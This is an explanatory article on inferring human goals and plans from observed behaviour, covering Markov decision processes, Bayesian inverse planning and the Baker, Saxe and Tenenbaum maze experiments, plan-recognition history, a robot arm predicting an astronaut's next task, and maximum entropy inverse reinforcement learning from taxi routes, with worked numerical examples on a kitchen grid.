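# Inferring human intent from observed behaviour: methods based on Markov decision processes and hierarchical plans

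## What does it mean to infer a person's intent, and why is it hard?

Intent inference means working out what a person is trying to do from what they have done so far. Robots, cars and software assistants that work near people all need some version of it. For example, a robot arm over a kitchen counter is about to lift a pan from the drying rack when a woman comes in and starts across the floor. The kettle is beside the rack and the back door is a little further along, so her first few steps look the same whether she is coming to make coffee or going out to the garden. The arm should wait if she is making coffee, because her hand will soon be next to the pan, but waiting wastes time if she is going outside.

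### Motion, action, plan and goal

The woman's *motion* is where her body is from moment to moment, which a camera can track. An *action* is a stretch of motion described by what it does, such as picking up the kettle. The psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007) point out in *'Obsessed with goals'* that the notion of an action refers to an end state, even when the person never reaches it. A *plan* is the ordered steps she means to take: fill the kettle, boil it, spoon coffee into a mug, pour. Her *goal* is the state of the world she is trying to bring about, here a full mug of coffee in her hand. *Intent* is the goal together with the plan. Someone else with the same goal might use the espresso machine instead, so a robot that has to keep clear of people needs to know the plan as well as the goal.

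Published work is looser with these words. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, surveyed recent research on robots that share tasks with people, and found "intention" and "goal" standing for anything from a strategy to a choice of object to a preference. They divide the field by what researchers try to infer:

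- intentions and goals, which may be broad (each team member takes equal turns), specific to the job (attach the red leg to the table next) or just a point in space (put the tool in the top-left corner);
- features of the person that affect the collaboration, like fatigue, capability or trust in the robot;
- motion, meaning the path a person will take or the next position of a hand.

Goal inference and motion prediction differ most in how researchers can check them. They can check a forecast of the woman's path by waiting two seconds and measuring the error, but they never observe her goal, and Hoffman and colleagues regret that the field has no clear definition of intent to score against. Forecasters can also predict her motion without inferring a goal, by extending her current speed and heading or by training a neural network on recorded walks. That is often enough for a robot that only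 has to avoid bumping into people, and the survey found high-level intent inference rare in such work. The kitchen arm needs more, because a forecast that she will stop at the counter doesn't show whether she wants the kettle or the pan.

The boundary is still blurry. In one system from the survey, a neural network generates the path from an inferred goal. Another first recognises the type of motion, such as reaching or installing, and infers the goal from that. Human observers also reason in both directions. Csibra and Gergely note that someone who sees a bustle in the kitchen as "coffee making" can predict both the cup at the end and the use of water, heat and coffee along the way. If the person then reaches for the tea bags, the observer revises the goal. Researchers have been slower to combine the two directions. Freedman and Zilberstein observe in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity,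 and Intent Recognition* that people working on these kinds of recognition belong to one community but rarely consider their methods side by side.

### The kitchen as a Markov decision process

Calculating what a person is trying to do requires a model of how someone with a given goal would behave. A common choice is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which models choice using states, actions, the effects of actions, and costs or rewards. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) built MDPs of small mazes to study how people infer goals from movement. Their method also applies to the kitchen almost unchanged.

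The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including which floor tile the woman is on, where the table and the arm are, what she is holding and whether the kettle is full. The *actions* are what she can do from there, such as stepping to a neighbouring tile, standing still or picking something up. The *effects* are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. In the mazes, every step succeeds. In golf, another example from Baker and colleagues, it is less certain where the ball will end up when the shot is harder. A kitchen is closer to the maze because most actions succeed, but some fail, such as when a lid sticks.

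The *costs* encode the goal. In the mazes, a straight step or standing still costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and the costs stop once the agent reaches its goal. Changing the goal from the kettle to the back door therefore creates a different MDP on the same floor.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Anything from the past that still matters must therefore be included in the state. If the woman will add sugar only when there is none in the mug yet, the state must record whether the mug contains sugar. Hoffman and colleagues doubt that people fit this assumption well, because perception often calls up past experiences that no compact state records.

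A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The *action value*, written Q, is the total reward expected from taking an action now and acting well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward for action a in state s, with costs counted as negative rewards. The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the woman is three tiles from the kettle with nothing in the way. A step towards it has a reward of −1 and leaves two more steps, so its value is −3. Standing still has a value of −4, and a step backwards −5. A perfectly efficient person would always pick the action with the highest value. Most models of real people instead use a formula called the softmax, which gives every action some probability and better actions more.

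All of this runs from goal to behaviour. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the evidence. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence given the goal. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal after the evidence. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, one multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the woman makes coffee on seven mornings out of ten and tea on the other three, and now reaches for the box of tea bags. If a tea maker would do that with probability 0.8 and a coffee maker with probability 0.1, the products are 0.24 for tea and 0.07 for coffee. Dividing by their total, 0.31, raises the probability of tea from 30% to about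 77%.

The MDP describes the woman's problem. The robot's problem differs because the state includes her goal, which the robot cannot see. This makes it a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), in which the decision maker cannot see part of the state but gets observations that give evidence about it, such as her position or gaze. The robot keeps a probability for each possible value of the hidden part, and its policy chooses actions based on those probabilities. Pausing to see which way she turns can then be worth the delay, because it helps the robot infer her goal. Hoffman and colleagues describe designs that nest the person's MDP, whose rewards depend on her goal, inside a larger model that the robot solves and in which that goal is hidden.

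### The principle of rationality

The likelihood rests on the *principle of rationality*, the expectation that agents will tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given what they believe. Baker and colleagues take this assumption from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose 1987 book *The Intentional Stance* is about explaining behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to an agent and expecting it to act on them rationally. *Inverse planning* applies the principle in reverse to infer which goal would have led a roughly rational planner to the observed actions.

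Babies seem to apply something like it before they can talk. Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, concluded that one-year-olds can identify an agent's goal and judge whether its way of reaching that goal is rational. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, describe the experiment and report the same result for nine-month-olds. The infants repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping across a rectangle in its way. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, the infants looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump than when it went straight across, a path they had never seen it take. Psychologists read longer looking as a sign of surprise. On that reading, the infants had expected the circle to take the shortest route to the same goal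 rather than repeat the same movement.

In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) describe the *teleological stance*, which assumes that actions serve to reach goal states by the most efficient means available. The stance relates an action, a goal state and the physical constraints, and leaves beliefs out. The 1998 paper acknowledges that the experiments cannot rule out that the infants also credited the circle with wanting something. The stance fails when somebody acts on a false belief. A woman who looks for a mug in the cupboard where the mugs used to be seems irrational to an observer that knows only where they are now.

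The infant studies concern how observers interpret movement, and their results would be the same even if real people were very inefficient. A robot, however, depends on people actually behaving as its planner predicts. Hoffman and colleagues object that existing models leave out habit and impulse, and that what counts as rational varies with the person and the context. Movement without a destination is also hard to model. Schachner and Carey (2013) explain that movements count as evidence against a goal when they are an inefficient means to it, and then point to dance and ritual, which people all over the world regularly watch. If the radio is on and the woman waltzes to the kettle, a strict efficiency model counts every turn as evidence that she is going somewhere else.

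### Many goals fit the same actions

Intent would be hard to infer even if people were perfectly efficient, because the same action can serve different goals. A straight walk across the kitchen is the best route to both the kettle and the door behind it. Baker and colleagues call the inference *ill-posed*, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer, and compare it to vision, where the brain has to recover a scene from an image. Their example is a woman in the street who stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be taking an erratic route to a single destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be off on her next errand. The reach for the tea bags is also ambiguous because, as Csibra and Gergely point out, the person may want coffee and be wrong about what is in the box.

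Predicting an action from a goal is just as open-ended. Someone who wants coffee could start by planting a coffee bush in the garden or designing a new machine. Any human observer dismisses these options at once, but Csibra and Gergely stress that this sense of what is plausible is the output of the prediction system, so we cannot assume it at the start. Later theorists formalised the underlying concern by proving that behaviour alone does not determine goals.

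Observation alone is therefore never enough. Every method also needs a *hypothesis set*, the list of goals or plans that the observer considers possible. It then needs a prior over that set and a model of how goals produce actions, which supplies the likelihood.

Each of these can make the answer wrong. Suppose the woman has come for the pan, but "fetch the pan" is not on the robot's list. The probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 1, so the robot can end up assigning nearly all of the probability to the kettle. Or suppose the model assumes that people walk straight to their goal, and she steps around a wet patch on the floor. The detour then counts as evidence that she is going to the back door. The prior matters most early on. As long as her steps are equally likely whether she wants the kettle or the door, the likelihoods cancel and the posterior equals the prior. If the robot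 has to decide before she arrives, this may be the case for most of the time it has.

This also applies to methods that never mention goals or planning. The survey describes a group that recorded 400 reaches towards four object positions and trained classifiers to predict from the wrist which position a person was reaching for. The four positions are the hypothesis set, the recordings stand in for the model of behaviour, and the proportion of reaches to each position can act as a prior. Hoffman and colleagues regard explicit probability models as easier to interpret but very sensitive to the designer's choices, and neural networks as more flexible but in need of a lot of data about people, which is difficult to collect. Explicit models also require a lot of computation, since the observer may have to search a very large space of possible goals and beliefs and evaluate the candidates, while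 the person only had to plan for her own goal.

### From plan libraries to planners

Computer scientists first treated the problem as one of logic, under the name *plan recognition*. Henry Kautz and James Allen published a general theory in 1986, which Kautz (1991) worked out in full in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*. The observer has a library of plans and their steps. In Kautz's example, the plans are hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. If someone gets a gun, the observer cannot deduce a plan from that alone, because hunting implies getting a gun but getting a gun does not imply hunting. If the library is complete, though, the person must be hunting or robbing a bank. When the same person goes to a bank, the observer chooses the explanation with the fewest separate plans, which is robbery. Kautz recognised that the person might instead be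 cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. The theory cannot represent the fact that this is more common than bank robbery, and he named the ability to do so as a major advantage of probability. He also acknowledged that the approach suits stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list every way of reaching a goal in advance. His main concern was "keyhole" recognition, in which the person makes no effort to be understood, as with the woman in the kitchen.

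Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman's *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991) uses a knowledge base to build a network of linked probabilities, then looks for the most probable plans. If Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport, the prior probability of each plan makes a trip far more likely than a bombing, whereas a purely logical system may have no way to choose between them. The model still relied on a complete plan library, and in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (1989) Charniak and Goldman had admitted that they had no idea how to collect statistics for the probabilities they needed. One response was to model the person who makes the plan. In *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, Pynadath and Wellman (1995) argued that plans are the work of a rational agent with beliefs, preferences and capabilities, and that this separates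 plan recognition from pattern recognition. Their highway model raises the probability of overtaking when a slower car blocks the lane ahead, before the driver has turned the wheel. Baker and colleagues took the idea further, following earlier work on rational models, and used a planner to compute the probability of every action under every goal. Older probabilistic systems needed those probabilities in advance or had to estimate them from a large set of recordings. If someone moves the kitchen table, a planner can compute new probabilities without recordings of anyone walking through the rearranged room.

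## How does a Markov decision process turn observed actions into a probability for each goal?

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for each goal. To get it, Baker and colleagues solve a separate MDP for each candidate goal and convert the resulting action values into probabilities. They then multiply the probabilities of the observed actions together and weight the product by the goal's prior.

### From action values to probabilities

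Solving an MDP means finding the value of every action in every state for one goal. In an open room, counting is enough, because the value of a step is minus the length of the shortest route that starts with it. Where there are walls, or actions that can fail, a computer can use *value iteration*. It starts with a guess at the value of being in each state, recalculates each state's value from those of its neighbours, and repeats until the values settle. The solution includes values even for steps that make little sense, and the observer needs these because people sometimes take such steps.

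The softmax rule turns the values into probabilities:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the action value when the goal is g, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum runs over every action a′ available to the person, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the modelled person favours actions with higher values.

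The relative probabilities of actions depend only on the gaps between their values. If one action is better than another by 2 units of cost, it is exp(2β) times as likely, or about 7.4 times when β is 1. At β = 0, the person chooses actions at random. At a very high β, the person nearly always takes the best action, so a single detour from the best route to a goal all but rules that goal out. β also depends on the unit of cost. Measuring cost in half-tiles instead of tiles doubles every gap, so β must halve to describe the same person. An estimate of β from one study therefore means little in another study with different costs.

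Q usually gives the value of an action if the person acts optimally afterwards. Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), sets out the mathematics in full. Its Q instead averages over the actions that a person with the same β might take later, including mistakes. A sloppy walker's expected cost is then higher than the cost of the shortest route, because she will probably stray from it.

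Under the Markov assumption, the probability of each step depends only on where the person is and what she wants. The probability of a whole path is therefore the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the posterior is

P(g | a₁ … aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

A camera records positions rather than actions. If actions can fail, the observer therefore has to add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led from one position to the next. In the mazes, every move succeeds, and each change of position corresponds to exactly one action.

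### Two steps across a kitchen

Suppose the kitchen floor is an open grid and the woman stands at (0, 0). The kettle is three tiles east, at (3, 0), and the back door is three tiles north, at (0, 3). She can step north, south, east or west, and each step has a cost of 1. The two goals have equal priors, β is 1, and Q is minus the shortest-path cost.

She steps east. If she wants the kettle, that step begins a three-step route and has a value of −3. Each of the other steps takes her a tile further away and makes the route five steps long, for a value of −5. So:

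P(east | kettle) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + 3e⁻⁵) = 0.711

If she wants the door, the good step is north, and east is one of the three bad ones:

P(east | door) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻³ + 3e⁻⁵) = 0.096

With equal priors, the probability of the kettle is 0.711 / (0.711 + 0.096), or 0.88.

She steps east again, from (1, 0). For the kettle, east is still the only good move, worth −2 against −4 for the others, so its probability is again 0.711. The door is now four tiles away, and she could get nearer to it by going either north or west. Those two moves are worth −4 each, while east and south are worth −6:

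P(east | door) = e⁻⁶ / (2e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁶) = 0.060

The products are 0.711 × 0.711 = 0.506 for the kettle and 0.096 × 0.060 = 0.0057 for the door. The kettle's probability rises to 0.989.

Two steps have taken the observer from an even split to near certainty, and much of that change depends on the choice of β. With β at 0.5, the first step east has probability 0.475 if she wants the kettle and 0.175 if she wants the door, so the probability of the kettle rises only to 0.73, then to 0.91 after the second step. The result also depends on the prior. If she goes out of the door on four mornings out of five and β is back at 1, the probability of the kettle is 0.65 after the first step and 0.96 after the second. These figures all assume that she wants either the kettle or the door.

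The same quantities give a forecast. To predict what she will do next, the observer works out the probability of each future action under each goal, then averages over the goals, using their posteriors as weights:

P(next actions | actions so far) = Σ P(next actions | g) × P(g | actions so far)

After her first step, the probability that she goes east again is 0.88 × 0.711 + 0.12 × 0.060, or about 0.63. The probability is 0.14 each for north and west, and 0.09 for south. A robot can use this forecast without settling on one goal. If the routes to both goals pass through the same tile, that tile gets a high probability even when the goals are equally likely.

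### Goals that change, and stops on the way

The kitchen calculation assumes one fixed goal, as in the model Baker and colleagues call M1. Under M1, every detour is a mistake, so the only way to allow for erratic paths is to lower β. But a low β fits most paths moderately well and none closely. The woman in the street who stops, turns and runs back would just be a very noisy walker. The paper's other two models cover the explanations an ordinary observer would probably try first, that she changed her mind or had something to do on the way.

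In the switching model, M2, the person may draw a new goal from the list after each step, with probability γ. The draw can return the old goal. With three equally likely goals and γ = 0.25, a real change of goal therefore has a probability of one in six per step. The update becomes

P(gₜ | steps to t) ∝ P(step t | gₜ) × Σ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁) × P(gₜ₋₁ | steps to t−1)

where the sum runs over the possible previous goals. In practice the observer takes the last posterior, moves it part of the way back towards the prior, and only then multiplies by the new likelihood. In the kitchen, with γ = 0.25, the kettle's 0.88 slips to 0.79 before the second step counts.

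When γ is 0, the goal stays fixed, and when γ is 1, the person picks a goal afresh at every step, so only the latest movement carries information about the current goal. Baker and colleagues use the γ = 1 case as their simple rival theory, the last-movement heuristic H, under which the goal is whatever the person has just moved towards.

The difference appears when someone turns back. Suppose the woman in the example takes her two steps east and then two steps back to where she started. The table gives the probability that her current goal is the kettle, assuming β = 1 and equal priors.

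| Steps so far | Fixed goal (M1) | Switching goal (M2, γ = 0.25) | Last movement (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| East, east | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| East, east, west | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| East, east, west, west | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

If her goal is assumed to be fixed, the kettle remains more probable than the door even after she has walked all the way back. Under either goal she has made two good moves and two bad ones, but someone who wanted the door could also have gone north from where she turned back, which makes walking west less probable under that goal. The switching model gives the door a fairly high probability after two backward steps, and the heuristic does so after one.

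In the subgoal model, M3, the person may intend to pass through one or more places before reaching the final goal. The parameter κ is the prior probability of adding such a stop. To calculate the likelihood of a path, the observer splits it where the person reaches the stop, then scores the first part as a walk to the stop and the rest as a walk to the final goal. Summing over all possible stops gives the probability of each final goal.

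A model with stops can explain any path, since there could be a stop at every bend. However, the prior probability of having a stop is divided among all the places where the stop could be. In a maze of 153 squares, if κ is 0.5 and the model allows at most one stop, the prior probability of a stop at one particular square is roughly 150 times lower than that of no stop. A long detour, or the same modest detour on several different days, provides enough evidence to outweigh this lower prior, but a small wobble does not. Baker and colleagues identify this as a form of Occam's razor that comes with Bayesian inference and needs no extra rule.

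The idea also explains part of the infant research. In the jumping-circle experiment, a second group of infants had watched the circle follow the same curved path with nothing in its way, and at the test they looked equally long at the curved and straight paths. The model in Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* reproduces the behaviour of both groups. When there is an obstacle, it infers a simple goal and strongly predicts the straight path once the way is clear. When there was never an obstacle, it infers that the curve was part of the circle's goal, and predicts the two paths almost equally. The researchers see the same logic in a study where an adult switched on a light by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most infants copied her method if her hands had been free, but few did if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself.

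### What people guessed

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments to find out which of these models best matches people's guesses. In the first, 16 people watched a small circle move through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. The circle represented an alien on its way to one of three places, marked A, B and C. A and B stayed in the two right-hand corners, while C moved between four positions. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. The 99 clips varied in length, and each stopped before the alien arrived. Participants picked the most likely goal, then rated the others against it on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely".

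People's ratings took into account routes that the alien had not taken. When it went around a solid wall, they rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal, because the way around was the shortest path to both. When it took the same route past a wall with a gap, their ratings for B were already lower by the seventh step, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

To score the models, the researchers scaled the ratings for each clip to add up to 1 and measured their correlation with the models' posteriors. A model with more parameters can fit noise, so they fitted the parameters on 50 randomly drawn ratings, tested on the rest, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the average correlations for all three experiments.

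| What people judged | Fixed goal (M1) | Switching goal (M2) | Subgoals (M3) | Last movement (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Experiment 2: the goal at an earlier moment | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 3: the next path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The second experiment used 95 clips from the same mazes and another 16 people. They saw the longest version of each path, with a red cross marking an earlier point, and rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. Two models must give the same answer for every point on a path: the one that assumes a fixed goal, and the one that allows for a stop but assumes that the final goal never changes. People's answers varied along the path, and both models predicted them poorly. The switching model combines evidence from before and after the cross. The lower γ is, the more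 a later step reveals about an earlier goal.

*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier conference paper on these two tasks, found that the same model performed best. It numbers the models differently, with subgoals as M2 and switching as M3. It reports a much higher score for the subgoal model on the retrospective task, 0.78, so that model's failure there may be less severe than 0.58 suggests. It also found that judgements made with hindsight correlated at 0.89 with those that other people made at the same points without it, so seeing the rest of the path affected judgements less than one might expect.

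Participants in the third experiment made a forecast, and its design was based on a smaller study in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. In that study, 16 people watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from four starting points, always passing through the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box. In one condition the spot was roughly on the direct route each time, while in the other the mouse detoured to reach it. People who saw the detours grew more confident with each run that the mouse would go through the spot again from a new starting point.

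The full version had 23 participants and eight conditions, which varied whether the alien's runs were direct, whether a wall stood in the way, and how far the possible stop was from the direct route. In each condition, participants watched four complete runs to one marked goal. After every run, they rated whether the alien, starting from somewhere new, would take the direct path or the one through the possible stop.

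People inferred a stop when the runs were indirect, but not when the wall explained the bend. They were more confident when the detour was longer and when runs from different places went through the same point. The subgoal model matched these judgements closely, with a correlation of 0.96. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct path, whatever the alien had done before, and its predictions were unrelated to people's. Allowing the goal to switch did not help much. An observer with that model can learn that the alien spends half its time heading for the stop and half heading for the goal but, as Baker explains, cannot predict that the stop will come first.

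No single model matches the participants' ratings best in all three experiments, and participants are unlikely to have known in advance which one to use. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen so far. As evidence, they calculated how probable the clips were under each model, without using the ratings. The clips were most probable under the switching model in the first two experiments and under the subgoal model in the third, the same models that matched the ratings best. A robot could make the same choice by treating the type of goal as one more unknown to infer, although this takes more computation.

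The fitted values of β are harder to interpret because they vary between experiments. The best-fitting value was 2 for the switching model in the first experiment, 0.5 for the same model in the second, and 5 for the subgoal model in the third. On the kitchen grid, those values would give the kettle a probability of 0.98, 0.73 and 0.99995 after one step east. Baker and colleagues offer plausible explanations for the differences. The paths in the third experiment were straighter. In the second, the instructions said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go, and judging an earlier moment may be harder. But if β reflects the task and the instructions as well as how rational people expect others to be, a designer can't rely on a value from one setting in another.

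The switching parameter γ has a similar problem. It rose from 0.25 in the first experiment to 0.65 in the second, which, taken literally, means people expected an alien to change its goal on more than two steps out of five. It seems more natural to read γ as the rate at which old evidence loses weight, and Baker and colleagues also describe switching as a forgetting factor.

### Why the last movement goes so far

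The heuristic's 0.96 in the first experiment is remarkably high for a method that uses only the latest step. One reason is that the circle in the clips was usually on a shortest path to a goal, so its latest step pointed to the same goal as its whole path. All four models made similar predictions on most trials.

The other reason is that this heuristic contains a planner. Because it is the switching model with γ set to 1, it still requires a solved MDP for every goal, and the values still reflect the walls and the gap. A step that increases the straight-line distance to B counts in favour of B if it is on the quickest route round the wall. The comparison between 0.97 and 0.96 therefore mostly tests whether people remember the path. It is a weak test of whether they reason about plans, because both models assume that they do.

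The trials that separate the two models come from the tenth and eleventh steps in the mazes with a gap. At the tenth step, the circle's latest movement fits A and B equally well, but if it earlier went round the wall and ignored the gap, it probably wanted A. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the switching model predicts, while the heuristic rated them almost equally likely. At the eleventh step, some clips showed another ambiguous movement, and people still favoured A. In others the circle moved clearly towards B, and people changed their answer at once. The fixed-goal model still favoured A in those clips because nearly all of the path counted against B, and the subgoal model captured the change only weakly. Only the switching model matched people in both cases. These few trials account for all of the heuristic's large errors and most of the large errors made by the fixed-goal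 and subgoal models.

Baker's thesis compares a planning model with a cue-based model that involves no planning at all. People watched two agents, one red and one green, move around each other and judged whether each was approaching or avoiding the other. In some layouts the red agent moved directly towards the green one, but people still rated its movement as ambiguous because the step made as much sense for fleeing as for chasing. The planning model gave the same result. The cue-based model treats movement towards another agent as pursuit, so it gave the same answer in every layout. This is better evidence than the narrow win over H that people take the surroundings into account.

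The heuristic has another drawback for a robot that the correlations do not show. It can identify a likely goal, but it gives no basis for forecasting the next step from that goal, because it assumes that people choose a new goal at every step. It also explained the clips in the first experiment worse than any other model, even though it came second at predicting what people would say about them.

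### Agreeing with people and being right

All of these correlations compare a model with human observers and don't measure how often either found the true goal, so a model that matched the participants perfectly would also make all of their mistakes.

Baker and colleagues made each clip by first choosing the circle's goal, then choosing whether it would go round the wall or through the gap. In one set of clips, the goal was B and the circle went the long way round. At the tenth step, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, and the best model also gave A the higher probability. When the circle then moved towards B, the switching model explained this as a change of goal, although the circle had been heading for B from the start. The guess of A was still reasonable, since an efficient traveller who wanted B would have used the gap. People's ratings agreed with the model because both relied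 on the assumption that the circle would move efficiently, which was false in these clips.

The participants also had a lot of help. The instructions described the circle as an intelligent being with a goal, and in the first two experiments the screen marked the three candidate goals. The models also received the costs and effects of every action. Baker and colleagues admit that nobody told the participants these costs and effects, but argue that people plausibly bring such assumptions with them. A robot in a kitchen starts with none of this information, and its action costs must be written by hand or learned from recordings.

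The results also do not show that people solve MDPs in their heads. Baker points out that two other mechanisms would produce similar answers in these experiments. An observer might imagine being in the agent's place and ask what she would do, or might rely on long experience of how people and animals move. The mechanisms would produce different answers only where people behave differently from how others expect them to. Baker cites work by Rebecca Saxe, a co-author of the maze experiments, as evidence that such cases exist and that observers in them tend to expect people to be more rational than they are.

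A robot built on those expectations would then mispredict the people around it. People's expectations might match actual behaviour for walking, chasing and searching for food, which are old and familiar tasks. Baker considers it plausible that people are close to optimal at them, but says the experiments tested only what people expect, and that actual behaviour still needed testing.

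## How do robots use these models to predict where a person will go or what they will do next?

If a person's job is predictable enough, a designer can write the goals and cost function by hand, as three engineers did for an astronaut sharing a cabin with a robot arm. A model can instead learn the cost function from recordings. An early large-scale trial did this with taxi drivers, and some neural networks that forecast traffic now include this kind of learning.

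### An astronaut with a script

McGhan, Nasir and Atkins (2012), in *Human intent prediction using Markov decision processes*, set out to predict what an astronaut working alongside a robot would do next. Astronauts rehearse their tasks from scripts and work in a cabin that engineers know in detail. In a journal paper with the same title, McGhan, Nasir and Atkins (2015) assume that the astronaut and the robot have separate jobs, so the robot only has to stay out of the way. Their system has three inputs: the sequences of goals they expect the person to complete, a short history of past actions, and how well the observed behaviour matches known actions. It outputs the action the person is most likely performing or about to perform. They call this task-level intent, although it is one step of a plan rather than the whole plan or its goal.

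Suppose the script for changing an air filter is to unscrew a cover, pull out the old filter, push in a new one and replace the cover. The astronaut has just unscrewed the cover, and her hand is moving into the opening. From the movement alone, she could be about to pull out the filter or check a cable behind it. Removing the filter is the better prediction because it is the next step in the script.

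Unlike in the maze MDP, the state here describes how far the person has got with her work, and an action is a whole task step, such as pulling out the filter. McGhan's dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Choice Using Human Intent Prediction*, limits the state to a minimal set of attributes that includes the shortened action history. The rewards have to favour actions that advance the scripted goals, or the policy would not follow the script. To predict the person's next action, the robot looks up the current state in the policy.

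The state includes the history because, under the Markov assumption, predictions depend only on the current state. The history is short because each combination of past actions needs its own state, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 12 possible actions, there are 144 combinations for the last two and 248,832 for the last five. But a short history leaves out earlier actions that may still matter. If the astronaut broke off a task six actions ago and means to go back to it, a robot that tracks only the last two actions can't use that information in its prediction.

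The 2012 paper proposes two kinds of model. A "simulated human" follows the statistical norms of people in tests, while a "human matching" model keeps learning until its output matches that of one particular person. McGhan and colleagues built their models offline from preliminary tests with human subjects, and used them to illustrate how predictions can improve with new data.

The dissertation splits the robot's problem into predicting the person's intent and choosing the robot's action. The robot chooses its action based on the predicted human action, its own goals and safety constraints. The two problems can be separated because McGhan assumes that the robot's actions do not influence the person's intent. Without that assumption, the prediction and the robot's choice would depend on each other, so the robot would have to solve both problems together.

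Experiments with human subjects showed that knowing a person's intent can help a robot predict and avoid conflict. They also showed that sharing a workspace need not make people perform worse, as long as the robot's arm does not distract them or get in their way. In simulations, the robot chose better actions when it considered both observed and predicted human actions.

The human-subject results make the assumption plausible for a well-behaved arm, but they measure performance, not the order in which people choose to do tasks. An arm that reaches across the filter housing may lead the astronaut to do another task first. Simulations that rely on the assumption can't show how much harm this does. One wrong prediction could also lead to another if it puts the arm in her way and changes what she does next.

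One of the three engineers has since added more information about the person to the model. In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026) argue that robots must also reason about the motivation and aggression levels of the people they work beside.

### Learning costs from taxi drivers

Preferences such as a driver's dislike of left turns are hard to quantify by hand, so *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses recorded behaviour to learn the reward function that people seem to pursue. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied IRL to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. In their model, the reward for a stretch of road is a weighted sum of its features, such as road type, speed and number of lanes. The reward for a route is the sum of the rewards for its stretches.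 The algorithm learns the weight of each feature.

The recordings do not determine the weights. If every weight is zero, for instance, all routes are equally good and any behaviour is optimal. An earlier method required the model's routes to have the same average feature totals as the recorded ones, such as the same number of motorway miles, but many probability distributions over routes can meet that condition. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the totals. It has a simple form:

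P(route) ∝ exp(reward of route)

Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. There is no separate β, because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

The maximum entropy formula looks like the softmax rule but applies to whole routes instead of single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. If the softmax rule values each first turn by the best route that follows it, each turn gets a probability of 1/2, so the route on its own gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Maximum entropy gives each route 1/3. This removes a bias against places with many branches, but it also makes predictions depend on how routes are counted. If a planner splits one road into two nearly identical lanes and counts them as separate routes, the predicted probability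 that drivers will go that way increases.

Listing every route would take far too long, so the computer works backwards from the destination with a *soft value recursion*. When each action has a certain outcome, it is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) is the soft value of being in state s, and s′ is the state that action a leads to. Ordinary value iteration sets V(s) to the highest Q. The soft value is almost the same when one action is much better than the rest, but two equally good actions add log 2, or about 0.69, to it. In the example, this extra value raises the probability of the shared turn from one half to two thirds.

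To learn the weights, the computer starts with a guess, runs the recursion, and then works forwards to calculate how often the modelled drivers would use each road. If the real drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the computer raises the weight on motorways, and it repeats the process until the totals match. When each action has a certain outcome, the problem is convex, so the computer cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

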